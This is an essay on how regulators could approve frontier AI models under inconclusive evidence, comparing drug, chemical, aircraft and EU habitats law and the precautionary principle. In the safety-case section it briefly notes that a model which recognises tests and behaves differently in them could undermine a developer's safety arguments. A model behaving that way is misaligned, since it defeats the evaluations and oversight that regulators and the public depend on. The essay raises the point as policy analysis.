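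Under federal regulations, the FDA has 60 days to decide whether an application is complete enough to review (eCFR). This screening step does not assess danger. An AI regulator could likewise return incomplete applications before its few experts spent weeks on them.

The default is reversed for clinical trials. A company can begin testing a drug on people 30 days after it sends the FDA the required information, unless the FDA imposes a "clinical hold", for instance because the drug poses an unreasonable risk to the participants. The FDA must give its reasons in writing and respond within 30 days to a request to lift the hold. So a trial can go ahead if the FDA doesn't respond, but sales still need its approval. This makes sense, because a company that had to prove safety before any trial could never gather the proof. The trials are also small and supervised, and the participants have normally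 agreed to take the risk.

To withdraw an approved drug, the FDA has to start the case, but it only has to find that new evidence, taken together with the old, means the drug "is not shown to be safe". It does not have to prove that the drug is dangerous. If a hazard is imminent, the head of the health department can suspend approval immediately and hold the hearing afterwards. A company can challenge a refusal or withdrawal in a federal appeals court, but the court must accept the FDA's findings of fact if substantial evidence supports them, and the order normally stays in force during the appeal.

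### Protected habitats

The strictest of these rules comes from the EU's Habitats Directive of 1992, as interpreted by the Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU). The leading judgment is *Waddenvereniging and Vogelbeschermingsvereniging* (2004), usually called *Waddenzee*. The Dutch government had licensed boats to dredge for cockles in the Wadden Sea, a protected area. Two conservation groups argued that the dredging damaged the seabed and took food from oystercatchers and eider ducks. Most studies did not clearly show significant harm, so the case was about what to do when the evidence is inconclusive.

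The CJEU found two tests in Article 6(3) of the directive. An authority must order a full assessment unless it can exclude a significant effect "on the basis of objective information". After the assessment, it may consent only if it has made certain that the project will not harm the site's integrity, which means that "no reasonable scientific doubt remains"; otherwise it must refuse. The Dutch court had asked whether the absence of *obvious* doubt would be enough, and the CJEU set a higher standard.

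Under the EU Habitats Directive, the burden is formally on the authority, which must be certain that a project will not harm a protected site, but the applicant loses if the evidence is not convincing. A good record does not remove the need for assessment. In the Waddenzee case, boats had dredged for cockles in the Dutch Wadden Sea for many years, and the court still treated each annual licence as a new project that needed its own assessment. American regulators do almost the opposite when they clear a medical device because it resembles an older one.

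This strictness has limits. The doubt must be reasonable and scientific, so a harm that is only imaginable is not enough to stop a project. An effect counts as significant only if it could undermine the site's conservation objectives. Under Article 6(4), a government can approve a project despite a negative assessment if there is no alternative, there are "imperative reasons of overriding public interest", and it compensates for the damage. A project's benefits count only under this exception, which the government must justify. The permissible reasons are narrower where the site has a priority habitat or species.

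### One inconclusive result under each rule

The table puts the rules in order, from approving unless someone shows danger to refusing unless someone removes the doubt.

| Regime | Who has the burden | What clearance requires | If the evidence is inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| US chemicals before 2016 | Regulator | No finding at all | The product usually goes ahead |
| US chemicals now | Shared | "Not likely" to present an unreasonable risk | The regulator must limit or prohibit it |
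| US aircraft | Applicant | Compliance with each requirement | No certificate until the applicant shows compliance |
| US drugs | Applicant | Adequate tests that show safety, and substantial evidence of benefit | Refusal |
| EU habitats | Applicant, in practice | No reasonable scientific doubt | Refusal, unless an overriding public interest applies |

The order of aircraft and drugs is debatable. I have put drugs lower because a regulator can refuse a drug for "insufficient information" alone, whereas an aircraft applicant mainly has to meet requirements it knows in advance. The order reflects only how each law treats missing evidence, not how much risk it accepts, since an airliner has to be far safer than chemotherapy.

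Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial shows how much the choice of rule matters, because it could not establish whether AI had lowered novices' chances of success or more than doubled them. Under the old chemicals rule, a regulator would have struggled to stop the release of the models in that trial, but under the present one it would have to restrict them until better evidence arrived. An aircraft-style regulator would need to have set a limit beforehand. If that limit was a doubling of novices' chances of success, the developer would not yet have shown compliance. The drug and habitats rules would both lead to refusal because the results do not show safety.

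The habitats rule might stop frontier releases. An authority applying *Waddenzee* could have refused Claude Opus 4.6 simply because Anthropic could not confidently rule out that the model would help a state develop weapons of mass destruction. The exception for overriding public interest would not help much, because a government cannot make up for a pandemic the way it can replace a damaged wetland with a new one.

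### Where the comparison with drugs breaks down

Proposals for an "FDA for AI" are based on the drug rule, which depends heavily on the label. The FDA considers whether a drug is safe under the conditions in its proposed labelling, such as a certain dose for adults with high blood pressure. A label for a frontier model would have to cover everything from tax advice to protein design, so it would not narrow the safety review. American doctors can prescribe drugs for uses that are not on the label, but a trained person still has to write the prescription, and nobody plays that role between a chatbot and its user.

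Drug trials have a control group and include people the drug might harm. If a side effect strikes one patient in 1,000, a trial that gives the drug to 3,000 people has a 95% chance of including at least one case. Researchers can also run a controlled trial of an AI model by randomly assigning novices to use it or go without, but the trial does not include the possible victims of an attack. No trial of a practical size would reveal that a model helps one user in 100 million cause a disaster.

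The benefits are also harder to weigh. A cancer patient who takes a toxic drug bears the risk and hopes for the benefit, but a programmer who uses a frontier model may save an hour while strangers bear a slightly higher risk of an attack. *Certified Safe* argues similarly that developers collect most of the rewards while the risks fall on the whole population. A regulator could measure the benefit of one use, such as diagnosing a disease, but it still would not know whether the model as a whole was worth the risk.

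Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist and historian of the FDA, and Carson Ezell raise further doubts in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They argue that it is hard to define the product an approval would cover, because a developer may update a model every few weeks and its customers may retrain it or connect it to new tools. Several companies may also share responsibility for the result. The harms, they add, are deeply uncertain, and some could spread from one system or user to others. Carpenter and Ezell suggest that regulators first learn from less ambitious rules and better tests, but they do not rule out approval for AI.

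Habitats law and chemicals law offer partial answers to these problems, though neither shows how to measure very rare harms. A habitats assessment starts from what the authority is protecting, so the authority does not need to know every use of a project. An AI regulator could likewise name a few harms, such as a mass-casualty attack or the failure of a power grid, and assess the risk of each, whatever the model is for. Under chemicals law, the EPA can designate a "significant new use" of an existing chemical after considering factors including how the use would change people's exposure. Anyone who wants to adopt that use must notify the agency and wait for a finding. An AI regulator could similarly treat control of laboratory equipment as a new use of a model it had cleared for conversation.

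### Whether safeguards should count at screening

Developers use safeguards such as training models to refuse dangerous requests, filtering questions and answers, and monitoring accounts. If reviewers consider these safeguards during screening, a very capable model may look harmless enough to skip fuller assessment.

The EU's Court of Justice dealt with the same problem in *People Over Wind and Sweetman* (2018). Coillte, an Irish state forestry company, wanted to lay a cable from a wind farm to the electricity grid. Silt from the work could have reached a river where the Nore pearl mussel lived, whose adult population had fallen from 20,000 in 1991 to perhaps 300. Coillte's consultants acknowledged that silt might escape without protective measures. Coillte nevertheless decided that the project did not need a full assessment, because of its distance from the protected sites and the protective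 measures in its design.

The court ruled that authorities may not take protective measures into account at the screening stage. Relying on them assumes that the project would probably cause significant harm without them, and the law requires a full assessment of any such project. Only that assessment can establish precisely whether the measures work. Counting them earlier would also make it easy to avoid the assessment and the public's right to take part in it. The Irish court noted that Coillte's measures were less strict than those in the wind farm's planning permission, which supports this last concern.

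Some practitioners disliked the ruling, and an article in Local Government Lawyer called the earlier British practice of counting such measures "commonplace common sense". The ruling does send some harmless projects to a full assessment. In 2023 the CJEU softened the ruling in *Eco Advocacy* by allowing authorities to count features that reduce harm if these are standard in all projects of the same type and the developer did not add them to protect the site. An authority that skips the full assessment must still explain how it became certain that there was no reasonable scientific doubt.

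NatureScot's *The handling of mitigation in Habitats Regulations Appraisal* (2025), guidance from Scotland's nature agency, gives examples of what counts as part of a project. A project's location and size normally count, even if the developer chose the location to avoid a protected site. Standard practice also counts if it is highly certain to work. Measures designed specifically to protect the site do not count, and neither do promises outside the application or plans that the developer will write later.

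The court's reasoning applies well to AI. A filter that blocks questions about pathogens is necessary only if the model might give useful answers, and a quick test cannot establish whether the filter will withstand a determined attacker. OpenAI's April 2025 framework, by contrast, counts existing safeguards when deciding which deployments to assess. Someone therefore has to judge what those safeguards cover before the detailed assessment begins, whereas the court wanted to postpone that judgement.

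The distinction in *Eco Advocacy* fits AI less well because it depends on the developer's purpose. Suppose a developer removes virology papers from its training data to reduce danger. On a strict reading, that purpose means the removal would not count in screening. But if the removal works, the model contains less knowledge of virology, and ignoring this would mean screening a model that does not exist. The removal is more like NatureScot's example of a project in a safer location.

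A better rule for AI would be to screen the model without any safeguard that someone could remove or get around. Testers would switch off the filters, use a version that does not refuse, and give the model the documents and tools an attacker would have. If removing the virology papers made a real difference, that difference would show up in the score, and reviewers would not have to decide whether the removal counts as a safeguard.

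This rule would send nearly every new frontier model to fuller assessment. That seems acceptable when there are only a few developers, though it would be wasteful for minor variants. A reviewer could exempt a variant that is no more capable than its parent and has the same safeguards, provided those safeguards have already passed a fuller assessment. The fuller assessment should take safeguards into account, since most people will use the model with them in place, but it should give them very little weight if the developer plans to publish the model's weights, because users can then remove them.

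### Proposals for approving AI

*Certified Safe* bases its proposal mainly on aircraft certification. It argues that this approach suits frontier AI because only a few companies can afford to train such models and they all develop them in much the same way. A regulator could therefore work with each company from an early stage, as the FAA does. The proposal goes further than drug law by requiring permission before training. To get it, a company would have to describe the model, estimate how its abilities will develop and show that the agreed security is in place. These checks come before training because a thief who steals the weights gets the whole model, whether or not the developer meant to release it.

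The proposal lists several ways it could fail. A company could use an unapproved model internally, where a regulator might not notice, so the proposal recommends stronger protection for whistleblowers. A compute threshold might be a poor filter, and the paperwork might slow American companies down. The hardest problem is writing the list of requirements. Aircraft engineers developed theirs over a century of investigating crashes, and still missed what the 737 MAX's software could do. Anyone writing such a list for AI today would be guessing at many of the entries.

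In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) propose starting with broad principles, such as a requirement that frontier systems be "safe and secure". Regulators would closely supervise how developers apply these principles and replace them with specific rules as knowledge improves. Schuett and colleagues argue that the risks are changing quickly, that developers are best placed to invent safety practices, and that regulators can judge a company's practices better than they can write detailed rules. They acknowledge that principles are more expensive to enforce and give developers less certainty. They also call for urgent investment in regulators' expertise, which the proposal depends on because a developer can claim that almost anything is "safe and secure" if nobody at the agency can challenge the claim.

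A developer can meet a broad principle by submitting a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting. The developer states a main claim, breaks it into smaller claims, and gives evidence for each. For a frontier model, the main claim might be that releasing it will not materially help a novice make a biological weapon. Britain began to require safety cases for offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha explosion killed 167 people in 1988.

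*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four arguments a developer could make for a model's safety. The developer could argue that the model is unable to cause the harm, that outside controls would prevent it, that the model can be trusted to behave well even though it is capable of harm, or that credible AI advisers judge the model safe. The first is the easiest to check, but it becomes unavailable as models improve. The last would be hard for a regulator to accept without already having good reason to trust the advisers.

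A safety case puts the burden of proof on the developer, but someone still has to set the standard it must meet. The standard matters because a whole argument can be less certain than any of its parts. If a case depends on five independent claims and each is 95% likely to be true, the chance that all five are true is only 77% (0.95^5). For 99% confidence in the whole, each claim would have to be about 99.8% certain. A developer can raise confidence by offering two arguments, either of which would be enough. If each has a 77% chance of being sound and they are independent, the chance that at least one is sound is about 95%. But they may well not be independent, because a model that recognises tests and behaves differently in them could undermine both.

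Preparing a safety case can also become a formality. In 2006, a year after engineers completed a safety case for the Royal Air Force's Nimrod aircraft, a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official 2009 review found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown successfully for 30 years, and so they missed the danger they were supposed to find. An AI developer that has released a dozen models without a disaster could easily make the same assumption about the next one. A regulator could guard against this by paying a separate team to argue that the model is dangerous, and giving that team the same access to the model as the people who wrote the safety case.

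## The precautionary principle and its limits

Laws on drugs, chemicals and habitats each determine what happens when there is too little evidence about one kind of product or project. The precautionary principle is an attempt at a general rule. *The Judicial Development of the Precautionary Principle* (Preston, 2017) traces it to West Germany, where clean air legislation of the early 1970s aimed to prevent harmful effects. Over the next two decades, the principle spread into treaties on the ozone layer, the North Sea, biodiversity and the climate.

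People can mean different things by the precautionary principle, and an official who invokes it to refuse approval for an AI system may be relying on a text that does not mention refusal.

### What the different versions allow

The best-known version is Principle 15 of the *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*, which governments adopted in 1992. It says that where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, a "lack of full scientific certainty" is no excuse for delaying cost-effective measures to protect the environment. A regulator can use this to answer a developer who insists on proof that a model gives novices uplift before approval is withheld. But the regulator still needs a positive reason to refuse the model and has to show that refusal is cost-effective.

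It is unclear whether the Rio wording applies to approvals. Australia's main environmental statute uses similar words, and in 2023 three federal judges disagreed about them in a case on a ring road in Western Australia. According to Maddocks' *A cautious approach to the precautionary principle* (2023), two of the judges held that the principle does not directly apply to a decision to approve or refuse a project, because neither decision "postpones" a protective measure. In their view, officials only have to keep the principle in mind and reason consistently with it. The third judge saw no real difficulty in applying it, since a refusal can itself be a measure that prevents damage. All three dismissed the challenge to the road. A legislature that wants precaution to support refusing AI systems would do better to say so explicitly than to copy the Rio text.

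Under a more permissive version, which the EU's courts have used, uncertainty allows an authority to act but does not require it to. The authority can therefore either refuse or grant approval on the same evidence.

The strictest version is the Science and Environmental Health Network's *Wingspread Statement*, which came from a 1998 meeting at the Wingspread conference centre in Wisconsin. The *Wingspread Statement* calls for precautionary measures whenever an activity "raises threats of harm" to health or the environment, and it places the burden of proof on the activity's proponent. The threat does not have to be serious or irreversible, and the measures do not have to be cost-effective. This is the only one of the three versions under which inconclusive evidence naturally leads to refusal, because the developer has to prove safety.

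The Wingspread statement does not set a standard of proof, so it is compatible with a rule as strict as the one in *Waddenzee* or with one that a developer could easily meet. It also calls for an open process that examines the full range of alternatives, "including no action", so an authority that refused everything without examining them would not be following it.

### Pfizer and the ban on antibiotics in animal feed

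In December 1998 the EU's Council withdrew permission for four antibiotics that farmers added to animal feed to speed growth. One was virginiamycin, which only Pfizer made. The Council feared that bacteria in livestock would become resistant to the antibiotics and that this resistance would pass to people, leaving doctors without drugs they used or might need later.

The evidence was mixed. Denmark had already banned virginiamycin, but the EU's scientific committee on animal nutrition concluded that the drug posed no immediate risk to public health there. It advised that a full risk assessment would have to wait for quantitative evidence of how much resistance passed from livestock. Denmark then sent a study on live rats as evidence that resistance could be transferred, but the committee replied that the study added nothing new. The Council went ahead with an EU-wide ban, and Pfizer sued.

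The EU's Court of First Instance upheld the ban in 2002. Segnana (2002) explains in *The Precautionary Principle* that the Council did not have to prove that the risk was real or how serious it would be, but it needed more than "a purely hypothetical approach to the risk, founded on mere conjecture". The institutions had to obtain as thorough a scientific assessment as the circumstances allowed, and the best available data had to adequately support the claim of risk. The court also rejected zero risk as a goal, because nobody can prove that an antibiotic in feed will never do harm.

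The Council could depart from its experts' opinion, provided it gave reasons of at least the same scientific level as theirs. The court thought this freedom was necessary because scientists on a committee have no democratic mandate to decide how much risk a society should accept. Segnana agrees, and the point applies well to AI. Evaluators can report that a trial is consistent with anything from no uplift to a great deal, but their training does not equip them to judge whether the public should bear that uncertainty.

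In a companion case about bacitracin zinc, another of the four antibiotics, the institutions had no committee opinion on the drug, but the court let them rely on opinions about the other antibiotics and on reports by international and national bodies. An AI regulator would often be in the same position, because the best laboratory trials concern models that are a year or more old when a new one arrives.

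The *Pfizer* standard would not be hard to meet for biological or cyber risks, where there are at least some measurements and a plausible account of how the harm would happen. It would be much harder to meet for a harm supported only by argument. But the judges asked only whether the Council had made a manifest error, so the Council could probably also have defended keeping the antibiotics on sale while it waited for better studies.

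### The Telstra steps

The most detailed judicial account of the principle comes from a dispute about mobile phones. In 2006 Telstra, an Australian telecommunications company, wanted to put two antennas on the roof of a recreation club in Cheltenham, a Sydney suburb with poor reception. Residents feared the radiation, and Hornsby Shire Council refused permission against the advice of its own officers. Telstra appealed to the Land and Environment Court of New South Wales, where Preston, the chief judge, set out a sequence for applying the principle:

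1. There must be a threat of serious or irreversible environmental damage.
2. There must be considerable scientific uncertainty about that damage.
3. If both conditions hold, the burden of proof shifts. The decision-maker assumes that the threat is real unless the proponent shows that it does not exist or is negligible.
4. Any precautionary measure must be proportionate to the threat.

Telstra's antennas did not meet the first condition. *Getting connected with the precautionary principle* (Bateman and Cashmere, 2006) reports that the court accepted expert evidence that the emissions "would not conceivably cause any adverse biological health effect". The residents' fears had no reasonable basis in evidence, and Telstra got its permission. Preston so did not need the later steps to decide the case, but other courts have used them. *The precautionary principle, the coast and Temwood Holdings*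 (Estcourt, 2014) notes that the Supreme Court of Victoria adopted Preston's analysis.

Whether damage is serious or irreversible depends on factors including how far it would spread, how long it would last and whether anyone could manage or reverse it. Decision-makers should also consider the cumulative effect of repeated decisions, which would help guard against the slow drift that occurs when reviewers compare each model only with the last. Australian courts disagree about how likely the damage must be. A South Australian court read "threat" as a likelihood or probability, while Victoria's Supreme Court accepted any risk that is not "far-fetched or fanciful", even a very unlikely one.

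Preston takes the second condition to require considerable uncertainty, and holds that the graver the possible damage, the more easily the condition is met. If a lack of *full* certainty were enough, every project would satisfy it. The uncertainty also has to be scientific. A hypothesis held by a minority of scientists can be enough if they reached it by rigorous methods, but pure speculation is not. If the damage is fairly certain, the principle is unnecessary because ordinary preventive measures will do.

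If the burden of proof shifts to a project's proponent and the proponent fails to meet it, the decision-maker must assume that the damage will happen. The decision-maker can still approve the project if social and economic factors outweigh that damage. Under American drug law, by contrast, missing evidence of safety is itself a ground for refusal.

Authorities can also attach conditions to an approval, within limits. As Estcourt explains, a planning condition must serve a planning purpose, relate fairly to the development and not be so unreasonable that no reasonable authority would impose it. Under an equivalent rule for AI, a regulator could require a developer to block questions about pathogens as a condition of approval, but could not require it to pay for unrelated research.

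In 2007 the law professor Jacqueline Peel criticised the two conditions in the *Telstra* judgment for assuming that scientists can measure the risks. She argued that the principle exists largely because conventional science had missed unexpected harms. Under the two conditions, a risk that is not yet scientifically plausible would never trigger the principle, and people would have to bear it however little the activity was worth to them. She also thought it too stark to assume that an uncertain harm is certain, and preferred that decision-makers compare the risk-weighted consequences of the available options.

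Preston replies that the statute refers to *scientific* uncertainty, and asks what precaution anyone could take against a threat with no scientific basis, other than banning every development that somebody raises an alarm about. This seems right as a reading of the statute, but it is less convincing as a general claim, because some precautions, such as staged release, work without a description of the harm. If a developer gives a model to 200 vetted organisations and monitors its use, it has some chance of noticing a harm that nobody predicted, and it can still withdraw the model. Peel's objection is therefore a good reason to make staged release routine for frontier systems, but a weak one for refusing a particular system because of a danger that no one can describe.

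Australian courts have held that logging did not meet the first condition, a real threat of serious damage, because the loggers took measures to protect threatened species. EU habitats law forbids counting protective measures at the screening stage. If an AI regulator took the Australian approach, a developer could argue that its filters removed the threat, and the burden of proof would never shift to the developer.

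### Precaution as a temporary measure

An authority that refuses approval because the evidence is poor has a weaker case once the evidence has improved or has had time to. In its communication on the precautionary principle (2000), the European Commission therefore asked authorities to review precautionary measures as new scientific data appear. It also asked that measures be proportionate, non-discriminatory and consistent with those taken in similar cases, and that authorities examine the benefits and costs of both acting and not acting. Authorities should also be able to say who is responsible for producing the missing evidence. The Commission noted that laws requiring approval before sale already put the burden of proof on the applicant. It did not recommend extending this rule to all products, and left the others to case-by-case decisions.

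World trade law imposes similar requirements, and they are binding. The SPS Agreement of the World Trade Organization (WTO) covers measures to protect human, animal and plant health, such as food safety rules and quarantines, and normally requires a risk assessment for them. When scientific evidence is insufficient, Article 5.7 allows a country to adopt a measure provisionally, based on the available information. The country must then seek the additional information needed for a more objective assessment and review the measure within a reasonable time.

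In 1999 Japan lost a WTO case over its rule that exporters of certain fruits test their quarantine treatment separately on each variety, to prove that it killed codling moths. The Appellate Body found that Japan had neither sought the information needed to show whether varieties differed nor reviewed the rule within a reasonable time. An authority can also go wrong by never deciding. In 2006 a WTO panel found that the EU had caused undue delay by suspending its approvals of genetically modified crops from 1999 to 2003.

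These rules do not govern AI releases, but they suggest that a precautionary refusal should include a review date, the question that research has to answer, and the name of whoever must pay for that research. If no one is named, a developer and a regulator could each wait for the other to run the trial.

A review date does not guarantee that a measure will be temporary. The Council called its 1998 antibiotics ban an interim measure that it could reconsider after further investigation. The ban never ended, and since 2006 EU law has prohibited all use of antibiotics as growth promoters. Most public health experts would say the EU was right about antibiotics, but a developer told that its model is being held back "for now" has some reason to doubt that the delay will be temporary.

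### The objection that precaution forbids everything

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein is probably the principle's best-known critic. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), he criticizes a strong version that requires regulation whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. He has few objections to the Rio version, which he considers sensible but modest.

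He argues that regulation also creates possible risks. A regulator that keeps a drug off the market protects people from side effects, but leaves others without treatment. A government that closes nuclear power stations prevents accidents, but may cause deaths from smoke if it burns coal instead. If a possible risk is enough to forbid an action, the strong version of the principle forbids both approving the drug and refusing it. It therefore rules out every option, including doing nothing, and cannot guide a decision.

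Frank Cross, another legal scholar, made a similar complaint in 1996. In a passage Preston quotes, he calls it a "truly fatal flaw" to assume that measures meant to protect public health cannot also harm it.

Sunstein argues that so many people find the principle helpful because they notice only some of the risks. The dangers of a new technology are easy to imagine, while the illnesses it might have prevented are not. People also dislike losing what they have more than missing a gain of the same size. So the principle appears to favour caution only because its users overlook the risks of caution.

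A defender could answer that the Wingspread text applies to the proponent of an *activity*, and that refusing permission is not one. This avoids the contradiction by assuming that harms people cause by acting matter more than harms they fail to prevent, but the distinction makes little difference to a patient who dies for lack of a drug. A regulator may reasonably give more weight to harms it authorises, but it needs an argument for ignoring the others.

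The philosopher Daniel Steel gives a more careful reply in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015). He points out that any usable version has three parts, which are a level of evidence, a kind of harm and a recommended precaution. It has the form "if the evidence that an activity leads to harm *H* reaches level *K*, take precaution *P*". He then requires the precaution to be proportionate, and divides proportionality into two tests:

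- *Consistency.* The version that recommends a precaution must not also recommend against it. If the evidence that *P* itself leads to harm *H* reaches level *K*, then *P* fails.
- *Efficiency.* Among the precautions that pass the first test, the authority should choose the one with the lowest costs and fewest side effects.

If the mere possibility of serious harm is enough to refuse an AI model, refusal itself fails the consistency test, because it might cause serious harm by delaying a medicine. A stricter rule could require a plausible mechanism, some experimental support, and a harm on the scale of thousands of deaths. A model with measured biological uplift might meet these conditions. A six-month refusal probably would not, because there is rarely comparable evidence that a delay of that length would kill thousands of people. The stricter rule can then recommend refusal without contradicting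 itself.

Steel's consistency test thus addresses the objection that precaution leads to paralysis, and his efficiency test addresses the objection that it always means a ban. If filters would reduce the risk as much as a refusal, with fewer drawbacks, the authority should choose filters. Neither test sets the level of evidence required. An official who disliked a particular developer could keep adjusting *K* and *H* until the rule forbade only that developer's model. The obvious protection is to fix both before the developer submits the model and to apply them to every developer.

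Sunstein would replace the strong version with an Anti-Catastrophe Principle, which applies only where an outcome would be catastrophic and nobody can assign reliable probabilities to it. In those cases, he thinks regulators can reasonably focus on avoiding the worst outcome, though they should still consider costs and choose cost-effective measures. These limits answer the objection that precaution treats every small or speculative danger as a reason to regulate. A regulator could withhold approval from a model that might contribute to a pandemic, but not from a model merely because it might give bad tax advice.

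Unlike Steel's consistency test, Sunstein's Anti-Catastrophe Principle does not by itself cover cases where approving and refusing a model could each lead to catastrophe. Some people in AI policy believe that holding back their country's best models would let a hostile state dominate the world. Others expect advanced AI to prevent a natural pandemic. If these claims had as much support as the claim that a model would help terrorists, refusal would fail Steel's test, and Sunstein's principle would not determine which catastrophe to avoid. Someone would then have to compare how likely and how bad the outcomes are, which these principles were meant to make unnecessary.

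### Precaution in AI policy

The opening statements of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI endorse the precautionary principle, particularly for systemic risks that cannot yet be fully assessed with the available scientific data. Developers who sign the Code therefore agree to consider where current trends in adoption and research are heading when they identify risks. A developer could not ignore a risk just because today's model is slightly too weak to cause it. This commitment is quite narrow, since it concerns which risks to look for and would not on its own justify refusing a release.

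The *International AI Safety Report*, which a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wrote for governments, calls the underlying problem an "evidence dilemma". If policymakers act early, on limited evidence, their measures may prove ineffective or unnecessary. If they wait for strong evidence, an ability may arrive too quickly for them to protect people against it. The 2025 edition mentions two approaches that governments and companies were exploring. The first is to agree in advance on measures that take effect when specified evidence of risk appears, and the second is to require developers to provide evidence of safety before release. The first is close to the permissive version of the principle, but without the discretion over whether to act, and the second is close to Wingspread. The report recommends neither, because governments asked for a summary of the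 science.

One critic of the principle, the policy analyst Adam Thierer, argues in *Permissionless Innovation* (2014) that people should generally be free to experiment with new technologies, and that governments should deal with problems as they appear. He warns that if governments build policy around worst cases, the best cases will never happen. Daniel Castro and Michael McLaughlin of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, applied this argument to AI in *Ten Ways the Precautionary Principle Undermines Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2019). They argue that precautionary rules raise costs and slow adoption, and that governments should wait for evidence of actual harm before responding with targeted rules.

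Responding to harms after they occur works well when they start small and can be corrected. If a hiring program discriminates, for example, a regulator can find the problem, fix it and compensate the victims. This approach does not work for harms that might be enormous the first time they happen, which are the main concern of frontier screening. Thierer allows exceptions for harms that would be immediate, irreversible and catastrophic, so the disagreement is about whether frontier models qualify.

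Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor raise an objection that is harder to answer in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to spread through society slowly, as electricity did, and argue that if they are right, drastic measures designed for superintelligence would do damage. In their view, trying to keep powerful models in a few hands would concentrate power and leave society dependent on a barrier that a single failure could defeat. They would put more effort into research that reduces the uncertainty and into resilience, such as better defences against hackers and pathogens that work whatever tools attackers use. In Steel's terms, they claim that restricting models fails the consistency test because it creates large risks of its own. But resilience takes years to build, and a regulator may have to decide about a model next month, so the argument is stronger against permanent restrictions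 than against a short delay.

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell reply to demands for more evidence. They note that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries delayed regulation for decades by calling for more research. They add that developers hold much of the relevant evidence about AI, so a government that waits for evidence before regulating may never get it. They therefore favour rules that produce information, such as duties to register models, document them and report incidents. Even someone who opposes withholding approval under uncertainty could accept those rules, since they impose little burden and the information they produce would show which side was right.

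### A hypothetical model with inconclusive evidence of uplift

Suppose a developer wants to offer a new model online and then publish its weights three months later. Evaluators gave 60 novices a harmless laboratory task that resembles one stage of making a virus. Six of the 30 who used the model succeeded, compared with three of the 30 who had only the internet. The model appears to double the success rate, but the 95% interval for that ratio runs from about 0.5 to about 7. Evaluators also found that the model can diagnose a failed cell culture from a photograph, which the developer's previous model could not do reliably. The new model's filters block most dangerous questions.

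At the first *Telstra* step, a supporter of precaution would say that a pandemic is as serious and irreversible as a harm can be, and that the trial and the photographs make the threat plausible. An opponent would reply that three extra successes could easily be luck, and that growing cells is very different from releasing a weapon. Both are right about the facts. The threat would pass the Victorian test, because it is not fanciful, but it might fail the South Australian one. It would probably satisfy *Pfizer* too, because some data support it. An opponent might add that the filters remove the threat, but that argument would succeed only if the regulator counted safeguards at this stage.

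The second step should cause less argument, since an interval that wide is considerable uncertainty under any interpretation of the term. It also matters whether more research could reduce the uncertainty. Evaluators would need roughly 200 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a real increase from 10% to 20%. A study of that size is expensive but possible, so the regulator could reasonably ask for it.

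The burden of proof then shifts to the developer, which must show that the threat is negligible and cannot do so with the existing trial. Its supporters would complain that it has to prove a negative, while its critics would answer that the developer can afford a larger trial and the public cannot. The American bills are divided by the same disagreement over who should bear the burden of proof.

A less obvious difficulty is what the regulator must assume when the developer fails. In a planning case, the assumed damage might be the loss of some woodland, which a council can weigh against a new road. If an AI regulator must assume a pandemic, no benefit of the model could outweigh it. The balancing that makes the *Telstra* approach moderate would then have no effect, and the approach would be as strict as Wingspread for any catastrophic risk that met the first two conditions. A better rule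 would have the regulator assume only the uncertain link in the chain, here that the model doubles novices' success at this task, and then ask how much that would add to the danger of an attack. Peel's preference for weighing the consequences of different options leads to a similar result.

At the final step, the regulator must choose a proportionate measure. It could let the developer offer the model online with its filters on, give unfiltered access only to vetted laboratories, and require the larger trial within six months. Advocates of a complete refusal could cite the trial by Zhang and colleagues, in which most novices had little difficulty getting risky information from commercial models. That result is a serious reason to test the filters harder before relying on them. But a complete refusal would also keep the model from vaccine researchers, and if the filters held up, Steel's efficiency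 test would favour the conditional release. Narayanan and Kapoor would probably say that the trial money would do more good if spent on screening synthetic DNA orders. A government can fund that screening as well, but it must still decide whether to clear this model.

The proposed release of the weights should be treated differently, because the conditions that make the online release acceptable would not bind people who had downloaded the model. The *Telstra* steps support postponing publication until the larger trial is finished, unless a model with the same abilities is already free to download, since postponement would then protect very few people. The delay would deprive the developer and its users of several months of open access. If the trial then found no meaningful uplift, the regulator would have no good reason to withhold the weights any longer.

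## Weighing a wrong approval against a wrong refusal

Suppose releasing a model might cause $100 billion in damage, and holding it back for a month would cost $1 billion in lost benefits. Assume for now that the developer can use the month to remove the danger completely. If *p* is the probability that the model would cause the damage, releasing it has an expected loss of *p* × $100 billion, and holding it costs $1 billion for certain. The two are equal when *p* is 1%. At 2%, a regulator should hold the model, even though 49 of every 50 such holds would prove unnecessary.

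The break-even probability is *c* / (*r* × *L*), where *c* is the cost of the hold, *L* is the damage and *r* is the share of the danger that the hold removes. If a one-month hold costs $1 billion and removes all the danger of $100 billion in damage, the break-even probability is 1%. If the month removes only half the danger, the probability doubles to 2%. If removing all of it takes six months and costs $6 billion, the probability rises to 6%. The formula is crude, and *L* has to include a money value for any deaths, but it lets people who disagree about a release identify which number they disagree about.

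The share *r* may be the hardest to estimate, because it depends on how much safety work a developer can do in the time. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models a regulator that promises both a ceiling on the monthly risk of losing control of AI and a delay of no more than 12 months, about the time a rival might need to catch up. The numbers come from judgements by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In this scenario, the final model's risk without protection is about 57 times the ceiling, so safety research has to halve it 5.8 times. Even if the developer does nothing else, each halving takes 2.9 months, or about 17 months in total. Development can take at most 30 months, 18 at full speed plus the 12 of delay. Nobody has measured how productive safety research is, and if it is less than 57% as productive as assumed, the regulator cannot keep both promises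 under any policy.

### When experts can give only a range

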